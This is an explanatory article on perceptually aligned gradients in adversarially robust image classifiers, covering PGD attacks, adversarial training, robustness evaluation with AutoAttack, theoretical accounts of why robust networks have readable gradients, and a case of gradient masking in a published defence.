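# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust networks

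## What are perceptually aligned gradients?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a list, such as "dog" or "cat". For any picture, one can compute how slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would change those scores. A map of these effects looks like static in most classifiers, but it shows edges and outlines in classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes. Using such a map to change the pixels so that a class's score rises also makes the picture look more like that class. Researchers call these maps perceptually aligned gradients. Their discoverers did not expect them, because the class labels are the only human judgement of appearance used in training. Vision scientists have since become interested in them as well, because they suggest that these networks might be better models of human and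 monkey vision.

### Input gradients and attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower a loss L, a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. (The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability.) Training differentiates the loss with respect to the weights to find how to adjust them. The input gradient, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), is the derivative of the loss with respect to the image x, with the weights held fixed. It has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss for label y rises as that value rises. Together, these numbers give the direction in pixel space that changes the loss most quickly. Some papers use the gradient of a class score instead, and the term "input gradient" covers both.

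For a small change δ to the image,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \langle \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \delta \rangle$$

The last term is a sum over every pixel value. If each value moves slightly in the direction that increases the loss, given by the sign of its gradient entry, the contributions are all positive and add up. With a hundred thousand values, a change too faint to notice can greatly increase the loss. An adversarial example is an image changed by optimization so that a network misclassifies it, with the size of the change kept within a fixed limit called the perturbation budget, ε. Two common measures of size are the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the summed squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value.

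The simplest attack takes one step, moving every value by ε according to the sign of its gradient entry. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \eta\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)$$

One starts at the original image or at a random point near it, computes the gradient there and takes a step of size η along it. If the image has now strayed further than ε from the original, the projection brings it back to the nearest permitted point. Under an ℓ2 limit that means shrinking the whole change; under an ℓ∞ limit it means clipping each value's change to ε, and the step itself usually keeps only the gradient's signs. Then one computes a new gradient at the new image and goes on, for a handful of steps or for a few thousand. (The loss goes up, so the name is odd: it refers to descent on the negative loss.)

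This form of the attack is untargeted. It raises the loss for the true class and succeeds if the model predicts any other class. A targeted attack replaces y with a chosen class and reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss for that class. A photograph of a dog therefore allows one untargeted attack, plus one targeted attack for each other class.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients directly. An attacker without the weights can query the network repeatedly and adjust the image according to its outputs, or build the perturbation on a different network and hope that it transfers. Transferred attacks are weaker than white-box attacks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the network that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, kept 46%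 accuracy against white-box PGD and 64% against transferred attacks. Experiments on people rely on transferred attacks because nobody can compute the gradients of a human visual system, and an attack by queries can require thousands of responses about a single image. For this reason, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compare people with a surrogate, a second network of the same design trained from a different random start, and treat the attacked network's own outputs separately.

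### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues wrote defence and attack as a single problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that increases the loss most. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, each training step first runs PGD against the current weights, often for seven steps, and then updates the weights on the resulting images. The inner problem has many separate maxima, and PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, so they treat PGD as about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients.

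Robust networks are usually trained this way, while standard networks are trained only on unperturbed images. The ε in the formula is the training budget, which is separate from the budget that someone later uses to build test images. That later budget can be ten or even a hundred times larger. This training is slow and usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs. Gaziv and colleagues needed about eight days on four A100 processors to train one robust network.

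Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried at a stated budget. Its dependence on the attack has caused problems for years, because a weak attack makes a network look robust. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of plain PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero, and PGD can't use it to find an attack. When they divided all the class scores of a CIFAR-10 defence with this fault by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, PGD began to defeat it.

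Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. On more than 50 published defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in nearly every case, and for 13 of them the gap was more than 10%. It became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that held over 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). An attack that still defeats a robust network within the stated budget is called a residual attack. Such attacks are common. At the 46% robust accuracy that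 Mądry and colleagues reported, more than half the test images are misclassified under attack.

### How large is a budget?

A colour image of 224×224 pixels, the common format for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 distance between two such images is at most the square root of that number, about 388, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one. Gaziv and colleagues put the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130, and estimate that people can still recognise objects after random changes of up to about 30. Dividing an ℓ2 distance by 388 gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is easier to picture when multiplied by 255 to convert it to grey levels.

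| ℓ2 distance | Root-mean-square change (grey levels of 255) | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | common training budget on ImageNet |
| 30 | 20 | estimated limit of random change that people withstand |
| 40 | 26 | many of the early demonstration images |
| 130 | 85 | typical gap between two photographs |
| 388 | 255 | black against white |

An average doesn't show how the change is distributed across the image. An ℓ2 limit restricts only the total, so turning a patch of about 17×17 pixels from black to white would reach a limit of 30 even if the rest of the image stayed the same. An ℓ∞ limit rules out such patches because it caps the change to each pixel.

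On CIFAR-10 the customary limit is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which lets every value in the image change by up to 8 grey levels. Croce and Hein write it as 0.031, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, also uses it for its attacks. Values of ε can't be compared directly across norms or image sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 there allows the same average change per value as a limit of 3.5 on ImageNet. The 8/255 limit allows an average change four times as large as an ℓ2 limit of 3 does on ImageNet, even though its ε is much smaller.

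### From dog to cat

PGD can alter a photograph of a dog to make a network classify it as "cat". With an ℓ2 budget of 30, the results look very different for a standard network and a robust one of the same design. The standard network's prediction switches to "cat" long before a person could notice any change in the image, and the remaining steps only add grain, so the final image still looks like a noisy photograph of a dog. The robust network's prediction takes longer to switch, and coherent features of a cat appear in the image. At the full budget, the image can pass for a picture of a cat. Gaziv and colleagues show a series of such images, in which a single photograph of a dog is altered towards each of eight other classes.

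Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) first reported this behaviour in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a paper mainly about how robustness can reduce accuracy. They plotted input gradients for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a nine-class version of ImageNet. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visually important features, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. They then ran PGD with much larger budgets than in training, using an ℓ2 budget of 40 instead of 1 on the ImageNet subset and 4.7 instead of 0.314 on CIFAR-10. Although the attacks were untargeted, the resulting images could often pass for samples of another class.

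They called these experiments exploratory and credited earlier work by Ross and Doshi-Velez, who had penalized large input gradients during training, without adversarial examples, and obtained more readable gradients for digits and characters. The large-budget images also showed that the gradients of robust networks were of some use, since following them led to recognizable animals. This answered a suspicion of the time that these networks might merely have useless gradients that stall the attack.

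A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation to generate and edit images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. To generate an image of a class, they drew a blurry random seed from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then ran targeted PGD for 60 steps within a budget of 40. The ImageNet network was trained with a budget of 3 and classified only 45% of photographs correctly, yet it produced recognizable pictures across the 1,000 classes. With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution images and turned sketches into photograph-like images. Some of the demonstrations allowed very large changes. The figure that pushes photographs towards other classes used a budget of 300, more than twice the typical distance between two photographs, so it is little evidence of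 what a small change can do.

In one failed attempt, they trained a network under an ℓ∞ budget to separate horses from zebras and nothing else, then pushed an image of a zebra towards "horse". The zebra did not turn into a horse, apparently because the network had come to associate horses with blue sky. A readable gradient therefore shows what a network relies on, which may be the background.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, gave the property its name and asked whether adversarial training is necessary for it. Their test case was randomized smoothing, a different route to robustness. One takes a base network f and replaces its scores by their average over random noise z added to the image:

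$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+z)\big]$$

Researchers can't compute this average exactly, so they estimate it by sampling many noisy copies of the image and averaging their scores. Given the averaged scores, a theorem provides an ℓ2 radius around x within which no perturbation changes the answer, a guarantee that adversarial training cannot offer. Increasing σ makes the classifier more robust but less accurate.

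Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network with noise of σ = 0.5, half the full range from black to white, and ran targeted attacks at ε = 40, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. The images took on features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. The base network in the main experiments was trained on images with random noise, not on adversarial examples. With σ = 1.0, PGD tended to produce a single instance of the target class, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered fragments of the class across the image. The images often lacked global coherence; a synthesized solar dish, for example, appeared as several overlapping dishes. The result shows that perceptually aligned gradients are not unique to adversarial training, though Kaur and colleagues preferred to use the raw class score as the objective because it gave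 more compelling images than the cross-entropy loss.

Researchers have since used the term for several things. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that Kaur and colleagues meant images made by following gradients over many steps, whereas Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, mean the look of the gradient itself. Srinivas and colleagues use the term for both, and also for the sharper maps that come from averaging a network's gradients over noise. A usable common definition is that people recognize the gradient as adding or removing features of a class. The looser usage matters mainly when someone measures one of these things and draws a conclusion about another.

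Meanwhile, researchers have continued to use the property. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applied it to diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step. Gradients from a robust classifier steer each step towards the wanted class. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still trains its guiding classifier with PGD for this purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks to measure distance when producing altered images that show what would have changed a classifier's answer. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) extends the idea to CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text.

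### How people judge alignment

The founding papers relied on visual inspection to assess perceptual alignment. Santurkar et al. and Kaur et al. showed randomly chosen examples, which guards against cherry-picking, but readers know the target class from the caption and look for it. Inspection also doesn't produce a number, so it can't be used to rank two robust networks whose gradients both look passable.

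Srinivas and colleagues supplied a number by bringing in a diffusion model. Such a model contains a denoiser D, which estimates the clean image behind a noisy one. The difference between its estimate and its input gives the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x, \sigma) = \frac{D(x,\sigma) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

They compared this direction with a classifier's input gradient using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on the internal activations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. By this measure, alignment rises with robustness, peaks at an intermediate level and then declines. They present the score as a proxy for alignment with the gradient of an ideal classifier, which they cannot compute. The proxy is imperfect because a picture's probability depends on its background as well as its subject, whereas a classifier needs only what separates the classes.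 LPIPS is another weakness. *SCOOTER* (2025) compared 15 image-similarity measures, including LPIPS, with human ratings of images from six kinds of attack, and none tracked the ratings reliably across all six. Those ratings were of whole images, with no fixed limit on how much the attacks could change them, so the finding does not refute a comparison of gradients, but it is a reason to include human judgments.

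Santurkar and colleagues had already found that using one network to score another's images can be misleading. Their ImageNet images beat those of BigGAN, then the leading generator, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which depends on how confidently another classifier labels the images. They did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The researchers attribute this to their images being adversarial examples, whose effect partly transfers to the scoring network.

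A newer automatic measure does not use a generative model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, reduce the image and the gradient to edge maps and compute how well the two coincide, using one gradient per image. Across 38 classifiers and vision-language models, the measure's ranking of two models by robustness matched that of PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues do not treat either attack as ground truth, so the measure is not necessarily wrong in all of the remaining 16% of cases. The measure may be useful for auditing, but it registers only where a gradient is strong, not how the image would change if one followed it. A gradient that traced a dog's outline perfectly would score highly even if following it never turned the dog into a cat.

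Only an experiment with people can test whether a perturbation changes what people see. Gaziv and colleagues showed each perturbed image for a fifth of a second and had viewers pick one of nine classes. If viewers choose the target class far more often than chance, the perturbation has shifted their choices toward that class, as it did the network's. The method helps distinguish ambiguous images, in which people see no class clearly, from class-changing images, in which they see a different class from the original. A network's error rate doesn't separate the two. The distinction is imperfect because viewers who see nothing clear must still pick a class. The experiment also tests images produced by many PGD steps at a particular budget, so a good result is evidence about the whole path and only indirectly about the gradient at the start.

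Most of these judgements, human and automatic, start at or near photographs. A gradient can look right there even if the network also classifies many things that aren't cats as "cat". *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the images that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was about chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

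## Why do robust networks have readable gradients, and do readable gradients make a network robust?

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Adversarial training penalizes it for using patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues devised an artificial classification problem in which the consequences can be worked out by hand. Their analysis explains why the static disappears from a robust network's gradient, but not why what remains looks like a dog or a cat. Later work turned to the geometry of photographs to explain that resemblance.

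### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Suppose an image is a list of 101 numbers and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first number equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each of the other 100, the weak features, follows a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and standard deviation 1. (Tsipras and colleagues used 95% instead of 90% in their example and left the number of weak features open.) The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 58% of the time.

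Averaging the weak features works far better. The average still has mean 0.2y, but its standard deviation shrinks to 1/√100 = 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations short. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.2}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 97.7\%$$

which beats the 90% available from the strong feature alone.

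An adversary who can change every number by up to 0.4 can shift each weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves the feature's mean from 0.2y to −0.2y, and accuracy falls to Φ(−2), about 2.3%. Each shift is small compared with the feature's own standard deviation of 1, but the shifts all go in the same direction, so they move the average by four of its standard deviations. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.4 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only that sign is right 90% of the time, with or without the attack.

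Both classifiers multiply each number in the image by a fixed weight, add up the results and output the sign of the total. The gradient of that total with respect to the image is the list of weights.

| Classifier | Gradient on the strong feature | Gradient on each weak feature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0 | 0.01 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Strong feature only | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
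| Most accurate combination | 2.2 | 0.4 | 98.8% | 4.3% |

The first gradient is spread thinly over a hundred weak features, and the second points along the one other feature. The third is the gradient of the best possible classifier on all 101 features, and about three quarters of its squared length still lies on the weak ones.

The margin is the total multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the answer is right. The worst change of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A weak feature with weight w adds 0.2w to the margin on average, but the attack removes 0.4w, so giving the feature any weight lowers the average margin under attack. The strong feature, which is right nine times in ten, adds 0.8w on average and also loses 0.4w, so it still raises the margin. Adversarial training therefore produces the second classifier. Tsipras and colleagues proved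 a version of this for support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier. When the weak features are at least about twice as informative as these, ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and under 1% with one. Adversarial training gives the strong feature's own accuracy in both cases.

A better classifier can't avoid the trade-off. After the attack, an example labelled +1 whose strong feature matches its label looks exactly like an untouched example labelled −1 whose strong feature doesn't. No classifier can get both right, and the first kind is nine times as common as the second. So a classifier with an error rate of δ on untouched data has a robust accuracy of at most 9δ. Any classifier that reaches 97.7% accuracy on untouched data is right at most about 20% of the time under attack.

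To see whether real images behave like this, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they restricted it to the well-correlated pixels.

In the toy problem, however, the strong feature need not be visible to people. Tsipras and colleagues argue that alignment comes from the choice of perturbations. Researchers keep the perturbations too small to change people's judgements, so a network that withstands them ignores changes that people also ignore. That is a good reason to expect less static in its gradients, but a network could ignore everything that people ignore and still recognize horses by the sky behind them.

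### Off-manifold robustness

For small budgets, adversarial training is close to ordinary training with an added penalty. Under an ℓ2 limit the worst small change points along the gradient, so the loss after the attack is roughly

$$L + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2$$

and minimizing it shortens the gradient. Training on images with weak random noise has a similar effect, which helps to explain the readable gradients that Kaur and colleagues found in smoothed networks. Still, a shorter gradient needn't be a more readable one. Srinivas and colleagues proposed that robust training shortens it unevenly, and that the part it removes is the part people can't read.

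They assume that photographs occupy a thin, curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. Almost every other setting of the pixels looks like random noise. From a given photograph, some directions run along the surface to other plausible photographs, such as one taken from slightly further left, and the rest lead off it to images that no camera would produce. Any gradient g therefore splits into a part along the manifold and a part g_off perpendicular to it.

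A network is off-manifold robust if noise perpendicular to the manifold accounts for little of the effect that noise has on its output f. With u for random normal noise of standard deviation σ and u_off for its perpendicular part, the measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2\,\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\sigma^2\,\|g\|^2}$$

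The second step replaces each change in output by the gradient times the noise, which is accurate when the noise is weak. This leaves the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. If perpendicular noise accounts for 5% of the effect, then 95% of the squared length lies along the manifold, and vice versa. A gradient with no preferred direction would score very badly. If CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, lay on a 100-dimensional manifold, about 97% of its squared length would be off the manifold.

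This equivalence follows almost directly from the definitions, so it can't by itself explain why robust training makes ρ small. It is also exact only as the noise approaches zero. For stronger noise, one has to assume the manifold is nearly flat, because otherwise a perpendicular step could land on another part of it.

A gradient along the manifold could still point towards any kind of photograph. To find out which way it ought to point, they consider a Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how probable every image is within each class and therefore makes the fewest possible errors. Its gradient has a simple form:

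$$\nabla_x \log p(y\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid y) - \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

The first term on the right points in the direction that makes the image more probable among images of class y, and the second in the direction that makes it more probable among images in general. Diffusion models estimate gradients of this kind, which are called scores. A change that makes the image more plausible without favouring any class contributes equally to both terms and cancels. The probabilities are zero away from the manifold, which leaves the formula undefined there, so Srinivas and colleagues define them for slightly noisy images, as diffusion models do.

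They divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, the pixels that are statistically independent of the label. In photos of cats and dogs in every kind of setting, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. They prove that a Bayes-optimal classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, the surface formed by the signal alone. They hypothesize that people find a gradient readable if and only if it lies on this manifold.

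How well the hypothesis explains readable gradients depends on the training images. If blue sky predicts "horse" in those images, the sky is part of the signal, and a gradient that adds sky meets the condition without producing a horse. Srinivas and colleagues concede that a large and varied set of classes may have no distractor at all, because backgrounds differ from class to class. ImageNet seems to fit that description.

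Their explanation for the effect of robust training is that shrinking the two parts of the gradient affects the loss differently. The network needs some gradient along the manifold to tell one class from another, so shortening that part raises the loss on the training images. The perpendicular part doesn't help classify those images, so training can remove it without raising the loss. In a linear model with a penalty on its weights, training removes the perpendicular part completely, because the weights end up as a weighted sum of the training images. They have no proof for deep networks. The argument also concerns the data manifold, while the theorem about ideal classifiers concerns the signal manifold, so the argument and the theorem fit together exactly only where the two manifolds coincide.

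The experiments support the argument fairly well. Srinivas and colleagues used gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training to train ResNet-18 networks (a common small design) to many levels of robustness on CIFAR-10. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then measured how strongly noise along and off the manifold changed each classifier's outputs.

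With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it, a regime they call weak robustness. Stronger robust training steadily reduced the sensitivity off the manifold and at first left the sensitivity along it almost unchanged. The networks in this middle range were accurate, and their gradients looked most like a diffusion model's score. This is the Bayes-aligned regime. Past it, sensitivity along the manifold fell too, accuracy dropped steeply and the resemblance faded, which they call excessive robustness. The order was the same for all three training methods, and the loss of accuracy came where the argument about costs predicts it. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels, they also trained networks far enough to see the decline. (The peak concerns resemblance to a diffusion model. Which training budget best changes what people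 report is a separate question, for experiments with viewers.)

In another test, researchers added a letter "A" to images of handwritten digits, so they knew which pixels were the distractor and didn't need to estimate the manifold. They then put noise on either the letter or the digit. Even a standard network reacted less to noise on the letter, but the difference was much larger for a robust network.

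The manifold account and the toy problem imply different ideal classifiers. In the toy problem, the most accurate classifier is brittle, and its gradient lies mostly on weak features that look like noise but carry information about the label. These features vary in every direction, so there are no perpendicular directions among them that training could remove without losing information. Robust training has to discard some of that information, and accuracy falls from 98.8% to 90%. On the manifold account, training first removes directions that carry no information. Photographs probably combine the two cases. The middle regime suggests that much of the static can be removed without lowering accuracy, while the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes suggests that some of it is useful.

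A change to an image can also stay on the manifold and still mean nothing to people. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* cites several studies that found adversarial examples among the outputs of image generators, which stay close to the manifold by design. In its own experiments, searches among a generator's outputs tended to end at such adversarial images when they measured distance by raw pixels or by a standard classifier's features, but led to visible changes of class when they used robust networks' features. If that is right, lying near the manifold is at most part of what makes a gradient readable.

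### The same predictions with a different gradient

A gradient's appearance can also be a poor guide to how a network classifies. A classifier turns its class scores f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function h(x) to every class score multiplies each exponential in the softmax by e^{h(x)}. This factor cancels, so the probabilities, decisions and loss don't change. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of h, and h can be anything. One could choose h so that the score gradient for every class looked like a teapot. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and concluded that a single score's gradient may carry no information about how a network tells classes apart.

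This trick does not change the gradient of the loss, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. But two networks with almost identical losses can still have very different loss gradients. For example, adding a ripple of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The problem is worst for images that a network classifies with great confidence, because the true gradient there is close to zero and even a small disturbance can swamp it.

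This distinction matters for some of the evidence on alignment. Kaur and colleagues followed the gradient of the raw class score, so the look of their images may come partly from a component of the score that doesn't affect classification.

The gradients of class scores could look like anything, so Srinivas and Fleuret asked why those of ordinary networks have any structure. They suggested that a classifier contains an accidental generative model. If each class score is treated as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability, its gradient is the score, in the diffusion-model sense, of that class's images. The gradient should then look more structured when the generative model matches real images more closely.

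They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, by training networks to have better or worse hidden models. To judge the hidden model, they generated images by following each network's score gradients and counted how often an independent classifier recognized the intended class.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
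| Hidden model improved | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Hidden model worsened | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Worsening the hidden model lowered accuracy by only three points, but it ruined the generated images and produced the noisiest gradients of the four networks. The clearest gradients came from the network with the improved hidden model and the one with the gradient penalty. The penalty's success surprised Srinivas and Fleuret because the penalty doesn't involve the probability of images, and they left it unexplained. Srinivas and colleagues later proposed that the penalty works because it mostly removes the part of the gradient that points away from photographs.

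### Training for readable gradients

If robust training produces readable gradients, training for readable gradients might produce robustness. Ganz and colleagues tested this by adding a second term to the ordinary loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_{t} \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_t(x),\; g(x,t)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_t is the score for class t, and g(x,t) is a target direction in which the image should change to look more like that class. The cosine is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the term rewards matching directions regardless of length. Training uses no perturbed images. Adding one common function to all the class scores cannot fully satisfy the term, because the target differs from class to class.

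Nobody has true target directions for the gradients, so the experiments used four substitutes. Three point from the image towards a different representative of the class: an arbitrary training image, the class average, or the most similar image in a sample from the class. The fourth is the difference between two scores from a diffusion model, which gives the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier. It was computed at a medium noise level because with too much noise the direction has little to do with the image, and with too little the two scores are almost identical and their difference has no visible content.

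The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: one arbitrary image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
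| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training with any of the targets makes a network much more robust than standard training does. Under ℓ2 attacks, the diffusion targets give nearly as much robustness as adversarial training, though they lower clean accuracy by 15 points. Under ℓ∞ attacks, they give much less robustness than training against such attacks. Ganz and colleagues think the cosine suits the ℓ2 norm better because it is based on Euclidean geometry.

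The crude targets do surprisingly well. Pointing every gradient for "cat" at one arbitrary picture of a cat gives 46.6%, better than pointing it at the most similar one. The benefit may come more from making the gradient steady and predictable than from what it depicts. However, on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the crude targets reached only 14 to 15% under ℓ2 attacks, while the diffusion targets reached 61.0%.

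On that transformer, adversarial training reached only 43.0%. The new method also did better on STL, which has 5,000 training images of 96×96 pixels, scoring 66.0% against 46.3% for adversarial training. Adversarial training is weak in both settings because it needs a lot of data and works poorly with transformers trained from scratch. A diffusion model also supplies information about what images look like that adversarial training lacks. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were about level, at 29.3% and 30.5%.

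Two further results make a link between alignment and robustness more plausible. Increasing λ raised robust accuracy and made large-budget attacks look more like the target class, although Ganz and colleagues judged the images by eye. Adding the new term to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points under the ℓ2 attack used in training, but from 19.6% to 23.5% under ℓ∞ attacks, which were not used in training. When the ℓ2 budget doubled to 1.0, the networks trained on diffusion targets also had higher robust accuracy than the ℓ2-trained network, at 30.4% compared with 18.8%. Their accuracy was only 1.9% when the ℓ∞ budget doubled.

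The toy problem shows that readable gradients do not necessarily make a classifier robust. Suppose a classifier's gradient for each label points exactly from the image to that label's average, as the class-average target demands. This classifier picks the label with the nearer average, so its weights are in the ratio of 1.6 for the strong feature to 0.4 for each weak one. It is about 98.7% accurate on untouched data and 3.6% under attack. Its gradients match their targets perfectly, but the targets include the weak features. The robustness that Ganz and colleagues obtained is therefore a finding about photographs and the networks they trained, and it could fail to hold for other data or other ways of making gradients readable.

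### Readable attacks with little robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) based a prominent defence, *Ensemble everything everywhere*, on what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The hypothesis failed for this defence. Their network receives each CIFAR image as a stack of copies at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour. They took the idea from the eye, which is always moving and sees most of a scene blurred.

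The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the earlier layers often still represent it as a dog. The defence therefore attaches a classifier to many layers and combines their predictions with a rule modelled on a kind of auction, which prevents a single overconfident layer from deciding the outcome. An attacker would then have to change the predictions of many layers at once.

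The attacks looked meaningful. Starting from a blank image and maximizing the score for a class produced recognizable pictures of that class. Without any adversarial training, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Adding some adversarial training raised this to about 78% and 51%, above the best published results at the time.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found that most of this robustness came from gradient masking. In gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist near an image, but the gradient there does not point usefully towards the nearest ones, so an attack that follows it misses them. The rippled loss described earlier is a simple case, because the slope at any one point reflects the ripple rather than the broader trend. *Measuring the False Sense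 of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

Here the masking came from the defence's randomness and the way it combined layers. Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. They also modified the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original evaluation on it. The evaluation found the example only 60% of the time.

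| Robust accuracy, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed, no adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Claimed, with adversarial training | 78% | 51% |
| Released version, AutoAttack | 62% | 48% |
| Released version, re-measured | 11% | 14% |

The last two rows give the fair comparison because they cover the same networks. The re-measurement does not cover the higher claims, which came from models with larger sizes, longer training or added adversarial training that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. The re-measurement used 100 test images per dataset and ten runs, with a spread of two or three points, which is small compared with the 51-point fall on CIFAR-10.

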